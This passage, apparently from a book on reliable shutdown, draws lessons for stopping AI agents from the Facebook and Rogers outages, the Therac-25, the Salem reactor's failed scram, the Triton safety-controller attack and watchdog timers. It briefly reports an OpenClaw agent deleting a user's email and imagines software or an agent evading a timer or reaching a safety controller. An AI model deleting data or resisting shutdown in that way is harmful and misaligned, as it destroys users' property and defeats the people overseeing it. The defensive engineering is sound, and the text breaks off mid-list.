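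Facebook's engineers could no longer reach the data centres over the network, and many of the tools they would have used to investigate needed DNS. Meta (2023), as the company is now called, adds that they lost access to every internal system, including monitoring. They had no way to send a repair command and no independent way to see what was wrong.

Facebook wrote that its "primary and out-of-band network access was down", but didn't explain why the out-of-band access had failed. When Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* asked about the faulty audit tool, the company replied that it had nothing to add to its blog post. Outsiders have suggested at least three explanations for the loss of out-of-band access, all of them conjecture:

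- George Metz, whose email Chapman (2021) quotes in *FB Outage AAR I*, guessed that engineers didn't have the numerical addresses of the emergency equipment and expected to look them up through Facebook's own DNS.
- Sinn, in *How to Not Cut Off The Branch You're Sitting On*, thinks the emergency network was probably inside the data centres that the failure had cut off.
- Hauke Lampe, whom Nussbacher (2021) quotes in *Facebook post-mortems*, guessed that Facebook had emergency access to only a few routers in each data centre, because a separate connection to every rack would have cost too much.

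Metz's guess fits Facebook's statement that losing DNS broke many of its tools, but the emergency network might already have been out of order when the maintenance began.

Facebook sent engineers to the data centres. The buildings were hard to get into, and Facebook had chosen routers and other hardware that were hard to modify even with physical access. It took extra time to activate the procedures for entering the buildings and working on the machines. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that employees were also locked out of their offices because their digital badges had stopped working. Facebook's account doesn't mention the badges, so it is unclear whether the badge failure delayed the repair.

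After the engineers restored the backbone, they couldn't turn everything on at once. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to normal might have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook had practised gradual restarts in its "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. No drill had covered the loss of the whole backbone, but the practice helped, and services returned without another general failure.

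The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022). The monitoring systems worked poorly for several more hours. Tens of thousands of engineers were checking their systems while thousands of machines reconnected, and some monitoring systems had four to ten times their usual peak load.

### Rogers, 8 July 2022

Rogers carried its mobile, home internet and business traffic over one shared core network. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecoms regulator, traces the outage to the sixth stage of a seven-stage upgrade. At 4:43 a.m., staff tidying up settings deleted a filter from the routers that feed the core. The filter had limited how much routing information (the directions routers exchange about where to send traffic) passed into the core. Without it,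 the core routers received more than their memory could hold, and by 4:58 they had stopped carrying traffic. Rogers had not set a limit on how much routing information the core routers would accept.

Rogers had originally rated the upgrade high-risk. But its risk formula lowered the rating after earlier successes, so after five stages without trouble, Rogers rated this change low-risk. Staff therefore didn't have to test it in a laboratory or get approval from senior managers.

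More than 12 million Rogers customers lost service, and many couldn't call 911. The radio masts still worked, so many phones stayed connected to Rogers instead of switching to another carrier for emergency calls.

Rogers engineers would normally have repaired the routers through a management network, but that network ran over the failed core. The Internet Society describes it as an out-of-band network that somehow depended on the production network, which an out-of-band network should not do. The company's network operations centre also had no backup connection from another provider. Rogers had to send technicians to the routers.

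It was hard even to assemble the technicians, because most staff used Rogers for their own phones and internet. Only a few had SIM cards from other carriers. Xona Partners' report gives these times:

| Time after the change | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | The core routers stop carrying traffic |
| 47 minutes | The incident manager starts a conference call |
| 1 hour 17 minutes | The chief technology officer tells rival carriers Bell and Telus about the outage and warns them of possible cyberattacks |
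| About 2 hours | Staff reach the network operations centre |
| 3 hours 56 minutes | Rogers notifies the companies that run the 911 networks |
| Nearly 5 hours | Rogers sends other carriers' SIM cards to its remote sites |
| About 14 hours | Engineers find the cause |
| 26 hours 17 minutes | The outage ends |

Finding the cause took more than half of the outage. At first the engineers couldn't read the error logs of the failed routers. Rogers had also made several changes that night, so it wasn't obvious which one to undo. The engineers first concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, but the mistake was in the routers that fed them. After finding it, they restored service region by region and limited how quickly phones could reconnect, a precaution Rogers had learned from an outage in April 2021.

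Rogers has since built a physically separate management network with its own routers. Outside providers now supply backup connections to the operations centre and other important sites, and everyone on the incident teams has a SIM card from another carrier. Rogers also limited the routing information that its routers accept and replaced the risk formula. Its most expensive measure, at $261 million, was a separate core for mobile traffic, which was unfinished when Xona Partners wrote the report. The second core should keep a similar mistake from taking down mobile and fixed services together. The SIM cards must have cost far less, and they would have let staff talk to one another in the first five hours of the outage.

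Xona Partners considered these measures satisfactory overall. But Rogers had also held emergency drills before the outage, and they had not revealed the missing backup connection or the shortage of SIM cards. The later drills that the report describes were tabletop discussions, in which people can agree to phone the operations centre without noticing that the phones would not work. Xona Partners recommended more realistic drills.

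### Hidden dependencies

Facebook and Rogers both had emergency plans, but the plans depended on things that the emergency had broken. A login can be one of these things. During an outage at the internet company Cloudflare on 18 November 2025, customers who weren't already signed in couldn't move their websites away from the failing service. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that customers had to pass a bot check to sign in and change their settings, and that the outage had disabled the check because Cloudflare provided it itself.

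The table turns the dependencies from the three companies into things to try with the main system disconnected.

| Dependency | What people lost | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | Facebook's internal repair tools | Reach the emergency controls by numerical address |
| Identity checks | Cloudflare customers' access to their settings | Sign in while the usual login service is off |
| Door access | Facebook employees' access to their offices | Open the equipment room while the badge system is off |
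| Staff telephones | Contact between Rogers employees | Reach the person on call without company phones, email or chat |
| Shared routers | Rogers' management network | Connect to the equipment while the main routers are off |

Most of the remedies are simple. Jeff Shultz, whom Kumari (2021) quotes in *Disaster Recovery Process*, recommended physical keys for locked rooms, kept somewhere the badge system doesn't control. Mauch (2021), in *Disaster Recovery Process*, recommended a printed list of emergency contacts and a backup conference line that people test. Mauch also observed that most out-of-band systems now run over the internet, whereas engineers once used modems and telephone lines.

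An emergency network can also deteriorate without anyone noticing. According to Sinn, companies often build one from old equipment, give it less attention than the main network and discover it is broken only when they need it. Sinn recommends testing it regularly and blocking any change to a device that engineers can't currently reach by a second path. Under that rule, Facebook would have had to postpone its maintenance if the emergency network was already down.

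### Disconnection drills

Engineers can test an emergency path by turning off whatever it might depend on and checking whether it still works. This is hard in a large company because nobody knows all the dependencies. If engineers block one suspected service at a time, they will never test the ones they have forgotten.

Meta (2022) describes BellJar, a testing system that puts a program on virtual machines and blocks all of their network traffic, as if everything else at Meta had failed. The engineers then list the services that the program is allowed to reach and run their written recovery instructions. If the program doesn't start, it needs something that isn't on the list. Teams new to BellJar usually begin with everything available and remove services until only the essential ones are left. Meta can then repeat the test automatically before it releases each new version.

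These tests showed that an authorisation check had made emergency tools depend on the web front end, so the tools might have failed in the kind of outage they were meant for. A routine upgrade of the programming language Python had also made recovery tools depend on obscure services. Nobody had decided to create either dependency, and later changes could add more, so one successful test is not enough.

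BellJar tests software, so it would not discover that a badge reader has stopped working or that the only person with a key is on holiday. Meta also holds drills in working data centres. In 2022 it began to practise shutting down a whole region, a group of data centres that share power and network connections. Meta (2023) reports that in the first version of the test, the program sending the shutdown signal also obeyed it, so it stopped before it had shut down all the other services. Meta later changed the program to ignore such signals. An agent that has to stop its own subagents could also stop before it has reached all of them.

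Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes more recent drills, in which the company cut the power to an entire region without warning and without first moving any work elsewhere. Meta tried this in regions that were not yet in use, then in its smallest working regions, and finally in large ones with important storage and AI systems. Few organisations could risk such a test, but most could start by cutting the power to one unimportant machine.

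Despite this testing, Meta missed a dependency. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that made the program that managed one data centre's services stop jobs that should have kept running. One of those jobs was a service the program needed, so the program failed too, and engineers couldn't use it to undo the faulty update. They moved users' traffic to other data centres and used BellJar's emergency tools to start a temporary copy of the program with the faulty code turned off. Most users noticed only a short interruption. Meta now requires regular team drills with these tools because engineers rarely use them otherwise.

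A company whose agent manages its servers needs only a much smaller drill. The company would disconnect the agent and the program that holds its passwords, and then the person on call would practise turning off a server without the agent's help. That person might discover that the controller's address was only in the agent's notes, or that the login code went to an inbox only the agent could open. The drill should include someone who doesn't normally do this work, since the usual expert may remember an address that nobody has written down.

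### Fast access and barriers against intruders

Facebook's engineers were slow to reach the routers partly because the company had secured them against intruders. Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's vice president of infrastructure, defended this in the company's account the day after the outage. He argued that the delay was worth accepting for "greatly increased day-to-day security", since such outages should be rare.

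This is a reasonable position for a social network. An intruder who took over the backbone routers could do lasting damage, while a longer outage mostly means lost money and inconvenience. The balance is different for an AI agent that is deleting records or sending payments, because the damage grows with each hour that people are locked out.

During outages in November and December 2025, Cloudflare's security systems kept staff from the tools they needed, and the company decided that getting past these barriers had come to take too long. Cloudflare protected those tools with its own security products, so a failure of the products could also block the repair. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered few tools. Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that the company created backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services, and that more than 200 people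 practised using them on 7 April. Wider access makes repairs faster, but it also gives an intruder more accounts to steal and more routes to try.

Security conflicts less with repair if the barrier is strict but doesn't depend on the system behind it. A room is hard to enter if it has a strong mechanical lock and the key is in a safe that takes two people to open, but a network outage doesn't make it any harder. A badge reader that needs the network may delay a repair crew much more during an outage without being any better at keeping out burglars. Facebook's defence justifies strong locks, but not ones that need the network to open.

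It also helps to separate the ability to stop a system from the ability to change it, as a switched power strip does. A company can then give more people access to the off-switch than to the repair tools. This would not have helped Facebook, because its backbone had already stopped and its engineers needed full control of the routers to restore it.

After the 2021 outage, Meta considered putting some of its monitoring on another company's computers. It decided against this because it would have been difficult to choose in advance which data to copy, and engineers would have had to use an unfamiliar system during a crisis. Those are good reasons not to duplicate a large monitoring system, but they apply much less to a second off-switch, which needs only a few controls that people can practise using.

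Network equipment can undo some mistakes itself, without anyone needing emergency access. Sinn describes a feature of Juniper's routers that requires an engineer to confirm a change within a set time. If the change has cut the engineer's connection, no confirmation arrives, and the router restores its old settings. This doesn't catch a fault that appears after the engineer confirms the change. Rogers had not set up automatic reversal on the routers involved in its outage, and Xona Partners couldn't tell whether it would have helped. Rogers has since introduced it on part of its network.

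## Hardware interlocks and independent shutdown in the Therac-25 and the Salem reactor

Like a router that undoes a bad change by itself, an interlock works without anyone having to notice the problem. When someone opens a microwave oven's door, for example, a switch breaks the circuit that produces the microwaves, whatever the timer and keypad are doing.

Interlocks matter most when harm happens too fast for a person to reach a button. The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, could deliver a fatal dose in less than a second. Its makers left out hardware protection that an earlier model had and relied on software instead.

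### The turntable of the Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, began selling the Therac-25 in late 1982, and hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. The standard account of what went wrong is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which draws on lawsuits and regulators' files.

The machine produced an electron beam that it could use in two ways. For tumours near the surface, magnets spread the beam and the electrons went straight into the patient. For deeper tumours, the beam struck a target that turned it into X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter that evened out their intensity. The filter absorbed so much that the X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times greater than the electron mode.

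A turntable in the Therac-25 moved the right equipment into the beam's path. Its third position held a mirror and a lamp, which operators used to aim the machine while the beam was off. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing would weaken it enough before it reached the patient.

On the Therac-20, the previous model, separate electrical circuits monitored the spreading of the beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded against unsafe settings. The computer only made the machine more convenient to use. On the Therac-25, AECL had the software both move the turntable and check its position. The company chose to keep only some of the Therac-20's hardware protection.

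In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explaining the figure. Parts of the software came from older machines that had treated patients safely, which gave AECL some reason for confidence, but those machines had hardware interlocks, so their safety record was poor evidence about the software alone.

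### Six overdoses and the readings on the console

Six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). AECL later estimated that the patient in Hamilton received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads.

| Accident | What the console displayed | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | Unknown; the printout was off | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
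| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | "No dose" | Severe hip injury; died of cancer that November |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown | Chronic skin ulcer, later repaired by surgery |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 6 units delivered out of 202 | Paralysis; died of complications five months later |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | "Malfunction 54" | Died three weeks later |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | Only the 7 rads from two earlier test exposures | Died in April of complications; already terminally ill |

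In the first Tyler accident, the operator mistakenly entered "x" for X-rays, noticed that the prescription was for electrons, moved the cursor up, changed the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen, all in less than eight seconds. The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's bending magnets, and it stopped checking for changes soon after it started setting them. The turntable therefore moved to the electron position while other settings stayed on their X-ray values.

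The operator turned on the beam. The machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also displayed a treatment "pause", the less serious of its two kinds of stop, and a dose far below the prescription. She pressed P to proceed, as she usually did after a pause, and the machine fired again. The patient was in a shielded room, the video monitor was unplugged, and the intercom was broken. He was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him, and he pounded on the door until she opened it.

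The console showed a low dose because the *ion chambers* that measured the beam saturated under such intense radiation and gave a low reading. This false reading started in a sensor, unlike the fake shutdown screen on a hacked phone. A sensor therefore has to be separate from the software and also work during the accident it is meant to detect.

The pause made things worse. An operator could override it with a single key up to five times before the machine required a full reset. Pauses were so common that they no longer worried anyone, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator testified that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible. In November 1985 the Canadian radiation authority had asked AECL to require a full reset after such faults, but AECL only reduced the number of overrides from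 five to three.

An emergency button would not have prevented these injuries. Later simulations of the first Tyler accident estimated that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, too fast for anyone to press a button. The operator could have prevented the second exposure, but only with an accurate display or a working intercom.

### Software repairs and hardware repairs

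AECL at first looked for a single faulty part. After the Hamilton accident, it blamed a small switch that sensed the turntable's position, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It improved the switch arrangement and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. This figure was one reason staff at Yakima did not suspect the machine when their first patient developed strange burns.

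After the second Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator worked out how to reproduce Malfunction 54, which depended on editing the prescription quickly. AECL then wrote to hospitals, telling them to remove the cap of the "up" key and tape its switch open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger.

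The 1987 accident at Yakima had a different cause. The software checked the turntable's position only if a stored number was not zero. It added one to that number on each pass through a routine that ran several hundred times during set-up. But the number was stored in a single byte, which can hold values only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at one of those moments, and the beam came on at full energy with the turntable still in the aiming position.

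Correcting the Tyler fault in the software would not have fixed the wrapped counter. A circuit that kept the beam off unless the turntable was in a safe position would have protected against both the wrapped counter and any other software error that left the turntable in the aiming position. An independent consultant had recommended a separate position sensor in September 1985, before the last four accidents, but AECL did not install one at the time.

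The final repairs in 1987 included that sensor. AECL also added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, without using the software, and interlocks that kept the beam off when the turntable was in the wrong place. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote afterwards that nobody could be certain they had found every software problem, but that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. The main advantage of an interlock is that its designers don't have to predict which bug will cause the dangerous condition.

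They do have to identify the condition and find a way to measure it, which is easier for a turntable than for an agent's work. No sensor can tell whether an email was worth keeping. But a bank can refuse any payment above a fixed limit, and an email provider can hold deleted messages for 30 days before erasing them. Both safeguards work without relying on the agent's software or on anyone noticing a problem in time, though neither is a hardware interlock.

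### Blown fuses on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether the older Therac-20 had the same fault. His centre used one to teach students. Whenever a new class started, the machine's fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times in a week, and then the problem would stop for months.

Borger found that the students made many unusual mistakes at the keyboard and that correcting them in certain ways blew the fuses. The fuses blew because of the same bug that had killed patients in Tyler. On the Therac-20, independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance, and Leveson and Turner report no injuries from it.

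The comparison is unusually good evidence for hardware interlocks, because nearly the same software error occurred on two machines and only the one without independent protection hurt anyone. But the fuses on the protected machine had been blowing since the centre acquired it, and nobody had treated this as a warning about the software. When an interlock keeps tripping, there is probably a fault, and somebody should look for it before the next designer decides that the interlock is unnecessary.

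### The automatic shutdown at Salem

The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey did have independent hardware for stopping its reactor, including two copies of the most important part, but both copies failed at the same time on 25 February 1983.

A reactor like Salem's stops when control rods, which absorb neutrons, drop into its core. Electromagnets hold the rods up, and their current flows through two circuit breakers in series. If either breaker opens, the magnets lose power and the rods fall. Engineers call this a *trip* or a *scram*. The design is fail-safe because a power cut or a broken supply cable would also drop the rods.

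The breakers used the same principle. An automatic trip was supposed to go like this:

1. Instruments detect a dangerous condition, such as too little water in a steam generator (which carries heat away from the reactor).
2. The protection system removes the voltage from a coil on each breaker.
3. The loss of voltage releases a latch. A lever then lifts a bar, and the breaker opens.
4. The electromagnets lose power, and the rods fall into the core.

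The latch, lever and coil together form the *undervoltage trip*. Each breaker also had a *shunt trip*, which, unlike the undervoltage trip, needs power to open the breaker. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage trip, while the manual switch in the control room operated both.

At 12:21 a.m. on 25 February, the reactor was at 12% power when the water in one steam generator fell too low, according to What is Nuclear's *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*. The protection system sent its shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. An operator responding to the low water tripped the reactor by hand 25 or about 30 seconds later, depending on the source. The rods fell, with no damage to the core and no release of radioactivity.

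A team from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US reactors, arrived the next day. Its questions led the plant's staff to re-examine a computer printout from 22 February, and they discovered that both breakers had failed that day too (Dircks 1983, *Salem Restart Status Report*). Operators had tripped the reactor by hand on the 22nd as well, so nobody noticed that the automatic system hadn't stopped it, and the plant restarted with both breakers defective. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine until then (Lochbaum 2012, *Fission Stories #106*).

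The backup had hidden the failure of the main system. People can know that a machine is off without knowing which switch turned it off, so after any real stop, somebody needs to check that each switch worked. The NRC later required plants to analyse every unscheduled shutdown before restarting. The same check is worth making after an agent stops. If its owner sends a stop message, presses a button in the app and revokes a password within a minute, the agent will probably stop, but the owner may never find out if the button did nothing.

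### Why a fail-safe breaker stuck

The protection system had removed the voltage, but the latches inside the breakers stuck. Inspectors found several likely contributors, including dirt, wear, a lack of lubrication, and corrosion from improper lubrication in January 1983. A design that trips on loss of power protects against a dead battery or a cut wire, but it still depends on a moving part, which friction can stop.

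The margin between the force the lever supplied and the force needed to lift the bar was small. The manufacturer, Westinghouse, rejected any breaker whose bar took more than 31 ounces of force to lift, but consultants measured 38 ounces on one in use at Salem. Westinghouse had set no minimum for the force the lever had to supply, so a worn lever and a stiff bar could each seem acceptable and still fail together.

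The plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them, and its January work orders classified work on them as not related to safety. Testing had not revealed the problem either. Staff tested each undervoltage trip, which an automatic shutdown depended on, every two months. Their weekly tests opened the breakers with the shunt trip, which worked reliably, and so did not check the undervoltage trip.

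The NRC's staff considered wear from repeated use the most probable cause of the failure. Testing an off-switch is still essential, but a mechanical one has a limited life, so its owner should know how many operations it can withstand. The NRC required Salem to determine this number and replace parts accordingly.

### Common-cause failure and the beta-factor model

In January 1983, one breaker stuck during a real trip at Salem's second reactor, but the other opened and the reactor shut down, which is the purpose of having two. Afterward, workers cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the undervoltage trips on all of the first reactor's breakers, and may have given them the same defect. Lochbaum reports that the workers used an unapproved lubricant, which may have made the parts stick.

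Even without that work, the two breakers shared a design, an environment and years of neglect, so anything that made one stick was likely to affect the other. Writing for the NRC, Minogue (1983) concluded more generally in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)* that such systems might be well protected against separate random failures and still be vulnerable to a failure they had in common, known as a common-cause failure.

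Reliability engineers often estimate its effect with the *beta-factor model*. Suppose that each of two breakers has a probability *q* of failing when needed, and that a fraction β (beta) of those failures come from a cause that disables both. The probability that both fail is then

P = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that both breakers fail for separate reasons. If each breaker fails once in 1,000 attempts (*q* = 0.001) and a tenth of those failures are shared (β = 0.1), the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081, so both breakers fail about once in 10,000 attempts. If the breakers were fully independent (β = 0), both would fail only once in a million attempts.

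The next table extends the example. For the third breaker, it assumes that a shared cause disables all three.

| Arrangement, with *q* = 0.001 | Chance that every breaker fails |
|---|---|
| One breaker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, with β = 0.1 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| Three, with β = 0.1 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Two, with β = 0.01 | About 1 in 91,000 |
| Two, fully independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A third identical breaker adds almost no protection, because when two fail together, the cause is usually one that the third would share. Making two breakers less alike helps much more. According to Minogue, a reactor had about ten events a year that called for a trip, so a hundred reactors would need about 1,000 trips a year. If 1 in 10,000 automatic trips failed, a reactor would fail to trip automatically about every ten years. With independent breakers, this would happen about once in a thousand years.

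These figures are illustrative, not measurements of the Salem breakers. β is hard to estimate because shared failures are rare and often come from something nobody considered, such as a lubricant. The model is most useful as a warning against multiplying small probabilities without checking what the parts share.

An agent's off-switches can easily share more than Salem's breakers did. If a stop button in a phone app and another on a website both send their requests to the same login server, an outage there disables both. For that kind of failure, β is 1, and the second button adds no protection. A relay on the power supply would share much less with the app.

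### The 1984 rule on diverse shutdown

In 1969, long before Salem, the advisory committee on reactor safety to the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, called for a study of how to keep common failures from preventing a scram. The industry argued for years that large changes were expensive and unnecessary. The events at Salem hastened the end of that debate.

The first remedy was to send the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. The NRC required this at plants made by Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox, according to its *Issue 75*. Each breaker then had two mechanisms for opening automatically, one triggered by losing power and the other by receiving it. Both still acted on the same breaker, so a jam in the breaker itself could keep both from working.

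A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.62, followed in June 1984. It deals with an *anticipated transient without scram*: an ordinary disturbance, such as a loss of cooling water, after which the reactor fails to trip. The rule requires certain plants to have backup equipment that is *diverse*, meaning different in kind from the normal trip system, "from sensor output to the final actuation device". The two systems may therefore share a type of sensor, but what comes after the sensors has to be different. The backup must also be independent of the normal system. The main requirements depend on the type of reactor, according to eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*:

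- Every pressurised water reactor, the type at Salem, needs diverse equipment that starts the emergency water supply and stops the turbine.
- Pressurised water reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox also need a second, diverse scram system that cuts the power to the control rods.
- Boiling water reactors need a second, diverse way to insert the control rods. They also need a system that can pump in a solution of boron, which absorbs neutrons, in case the rods don't go in at all.

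The rule doesn't require the second scram system for Westinghouse reactors such as Salem's. The NRC's staff proposed including them in 1983, but the text in force in August 2026 still names only the other two manufacturers. The equipment that the rule does require at Westinghouse plants may be enough in many cases. An analysis that Dircks cites found that, after a total loss of feedwater, stopping the turbine within about a minute and a half kept the pressure within design limits even if the reactor did not trip. The rule thus provides for limiting the damage as well as for a second attempt at stopping the reactor.

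The boron system is the clearest example of diversity because it does not use the rods, so a fault that jams them does not affect it. For an agent in a data centre, revoking its passwords is a comparable alternative to cutting its power. The agent may still be running, but it can no longer send the payments.

### The dispute over identical trip units

It is not always obvious how different a backup must be from the normal system. From 1988 to 1990 the NRC and the owners of boiling water reactors argued about one component, the *trip unit*. It compares the electrical signal from a pressure or water-level sensor in the reactor with a set value, and calls for a shutdown if the signal is out of range. Many owners had bought the same trip units, made by Rosemount, for both the normal trip system and the backup.

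The BWR Owners' Group's *Appeal From Staff Decision Requiring Total Equipment Diversity Under ATWS Rule* (1989) first argues that a trip unit is part of the sensor, which the rule exempts from its diversity requirement. Older plants housed the sensor and switch together, and nobody had asked for those to be diverse. The appeal argues that moving the switch to a rack at the other end of a wire did not make it more likely to fail.

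The owners also argued that the identical units were already diverse in how they operated. A trip unit called for a shutdown by turning its output off in the normal system and on in the backup. If a shared fault turned all the outputs off, the normal system would stop the reactor, and if it turned them all on, the backup would. The owners concluded that a shared failure of the units must cause a shutdown.

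But the argument leaves out a third possibility, that a fault keeps each unit as it is:

| Shared fault | Normal system | Backup system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs turn off | Trips | Does not trip | The reactor stops |
| All outputs turn on | Does not trip | Trips | The reactor stops |
| No output changes | Does not trip | Does not trip | The reactor keeps running |

NRC staff had evidence that something like this could happen. *Implementation of Alternate Rod Injection System (ARI) Diversity Requirements* (1991) describes a component that became defective after a change in manufacturing. Under certain conditions, it could keep a trip unit from operating when needed, whichever state the unit was in. The staff also rejected the claim that the units were part of the sensors, because the maker's data sheets and several industry standards treated them as separate devices.

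The staff had a more specific concern about a loss of feedwater, the water that replaces what the reactor boils off. In that event, the only automatic signal for a normal trip was low water level, and every instrument channel that could trip the reactor used the same kind of trip unit. The owners replied that six units would have to fail at once and that an operator would still have time to act. General Electric estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 100 million in one study. The staff answered that the study had not considered a common failure of the identical units across all the trip functions, which is the largest term in the total failure probability under the beta-factor model.

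The owners' strongest objections were practical. Replacing the units would cost about $170,000 per plant, or $800,000 at some plants with another maker's equipment. Using a study of one plant and assuming that 20% of failures were shared, they calculated that full diversity would reduce the risk of core damage from failed scrams by only 2%. They valued this reduction at $60,000 over 30 years. They also warned that the replacement circuit cards looked the same as the old ones, so a technician might install the wrong card or follow the wrong procedure, which could cause the kind of shared mistake that diversity was supposed to prevent.

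The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety had some sympathy with this. It wrote in June 1989 that "reliability is the objective, and not diversity per se", and that a different but less dependable component could make a system worse. The NRC's staff accepted the principle but expected the new units to be about as reliable as the old ones. The staff also pointed out that the owners' calculation relied considerably on operators tripping the reactor by hand. The staff's consultant found that the benefits exceeded the cost.

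In September 1990 the NRC's executive director for operations, James Taylor, decided against the owners. In January 1991 the agency asked plants to confirm that they complied or to schedule replacements, normally within two years. The committee that reviewed the case for Taylor had supported the staff, but called the comparison of costs and benefits indeterminate. It added that the sensors and final relays, which the rule exempted, might be a greater common risk than the trip units, and regretted that everyone had spent so much effort on a minor issue.

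The decision was probably right, because the owners' central argument assumed that a fault would always change an output, and the NRC knew of a fault that might not. Still, the advisory committee's principle is a good guide for choosing a second off-switch. A cheap smart plug from an unfamiliar maker differs from a server's management controller, but its owner may disable it if it often loses its connection. The second switch should differ from the first where the two are likely to share a fault, and it should also be dependable by itself.

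### The Triton attack on a safety controller

The failures at Salem and in the Therac-25 were accidental, but in 2017 intruders attacked the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malicious software that researchers named Triton.

Such plants normally have two sets of computers. One runs the process, and the other, the safety controllers, shuts it down if pressures or temperatures become dangerous. The Therac-25 lacked this separation. But the safety controllers at the Saudi plant could be reached over a network, and the intruders used it to get to a computer that could reprogram the controllers. From there they could have disabled the protection while the process appeared normal.

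The attack was discovered because the intruders' software caused a fault in some of the safety controllers. The controllers detected the fault and shut the process down, as their fail-safe design required, and investigators then found the malicious software. Nobody was hurt, but if the software had worked as intended, the safety system might have been useless in a real emergency.

Engineers have good reasons to put a safety controller on a network. They want to see its readings without walking to the cabinet, and they occasionally have to change its program. Only program changes require the controller to accept commands. A plant can send readings out through a link that physically carries data in only one direction, and allow program changes only when someone is at the controller.

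The controllers in the Saudi plant had this kind of control, a physical key switch that could block reprogramming over the network, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. An AI agent helping to run a plant could reach a controller by the same route as the intruders, perhaps while trying to clear an alarm. The key should therefore be left in the locked position and removed from the switch except during supervised work.

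## Stopping a device by withholding permission to run

A key works only if someone is at the controller to turn it, and many machines have nobody nearby. A city may own thousands of traffic lights, each with a small computer that engineers can reach only over the internet. The software on that computer receives every message first, so a stop command may not get past it if it has crashed or an intruder controls it.

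A server's management controller avoids this problem because it has its own processor and often its own network connection, but both cost too much for a traffic light or an air-quality sensor. Sending technicians to every device is slow, as the CrowdStrike failure showed.

Alternatively, the owner can give the device permission to run for a limited time. A timer that the software can't control stops the device unless the owner renews the permission, so the owner can stop it by not renewing. If the software blocks the owner's messages, it also blocks the renewals, and the device still stops. OpenAI's Control Room and the control rods at Salem are fail-safe in the same way.

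### Watchdog timers

Many small computers already have a simpler device called a *watchdog timer*, a counter that counts down with each clock tick and resets the processor when it reaches zero. Working software reloads the counter at regular intervals. If the software freezes, it stops reloading the counter, and the watchdog restarts the computer.

According to *The Grenade Timer* (Stajano and Anderson, 2000), engineers developed watchdogs for industrial control. Electrical interference in a factory could change bits in a computer's memory and leave the computer running meaningless code, with nobody there to restart it.

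A watchdog detects only whether something is still reloading the counter. The OpenClaw agent that deleted Summer Yue's email was still running commands, so a watchdog would probably not have stopped it. A malicious program can also reload the counter deliberately.

Stajano and Anderson describe a prepaid electricity meter that also runs a program from the customer's bank, which buys more credit when needed. If the bank's program gets stuck in a loop, the meter can't turn off the power when the credit runs out. A watchdog could deal with an accidental loop. But on a very simple processor, the bank's program can write to the watchdog's counter as easily as the meter's own software can, so a malicious version could keep itself running forever.

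Their solution, the *grenade timer*, is a counter that nothing can reload once it has started. The meter's operating system sets a time limit, starts the countdown and hands control to the bank's program. The program can finish early, but neither it nor the operating system can postpone the reset. After the reset, the processor returns to the operating system, which must be stored in memory that the bank's program can't change.

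This works well for a guest program that needs a fraction of a second. It suits a traffic light less well, because the light would restart at fixed intervals even when nothing was wrong. The light needs a timer that accepts an extension from its owner but not from the software the timer controls.

### Signed tickets

A team working at Microsoft built such a timer. Xu, Huber and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* and call it an *authenticated watchdog timer*. The owner runs a server, the hub, which signs messages with a private key, and the timer checks them with the matching public key. The system works like this:

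1. After a reset, trusted start-up code gives the timer the hub's public key and a period, such as one day. The countdown begins, and no software can cancel it or change these settings before the next reset.
2. The device's ordinary software asks the timer for a *nonce*, a random number that the timer will accept only once.
3. The software sends the hub the nonce and a signed statement of which firmware the device is running.
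4. If the hub approves, it sends back a ticket. The ticket contains the nonce, a number of extra seconds and a signature that covers both.
5. The software passes the ticket to the timer, which checks the signature and the nonce and then adds the extra time.
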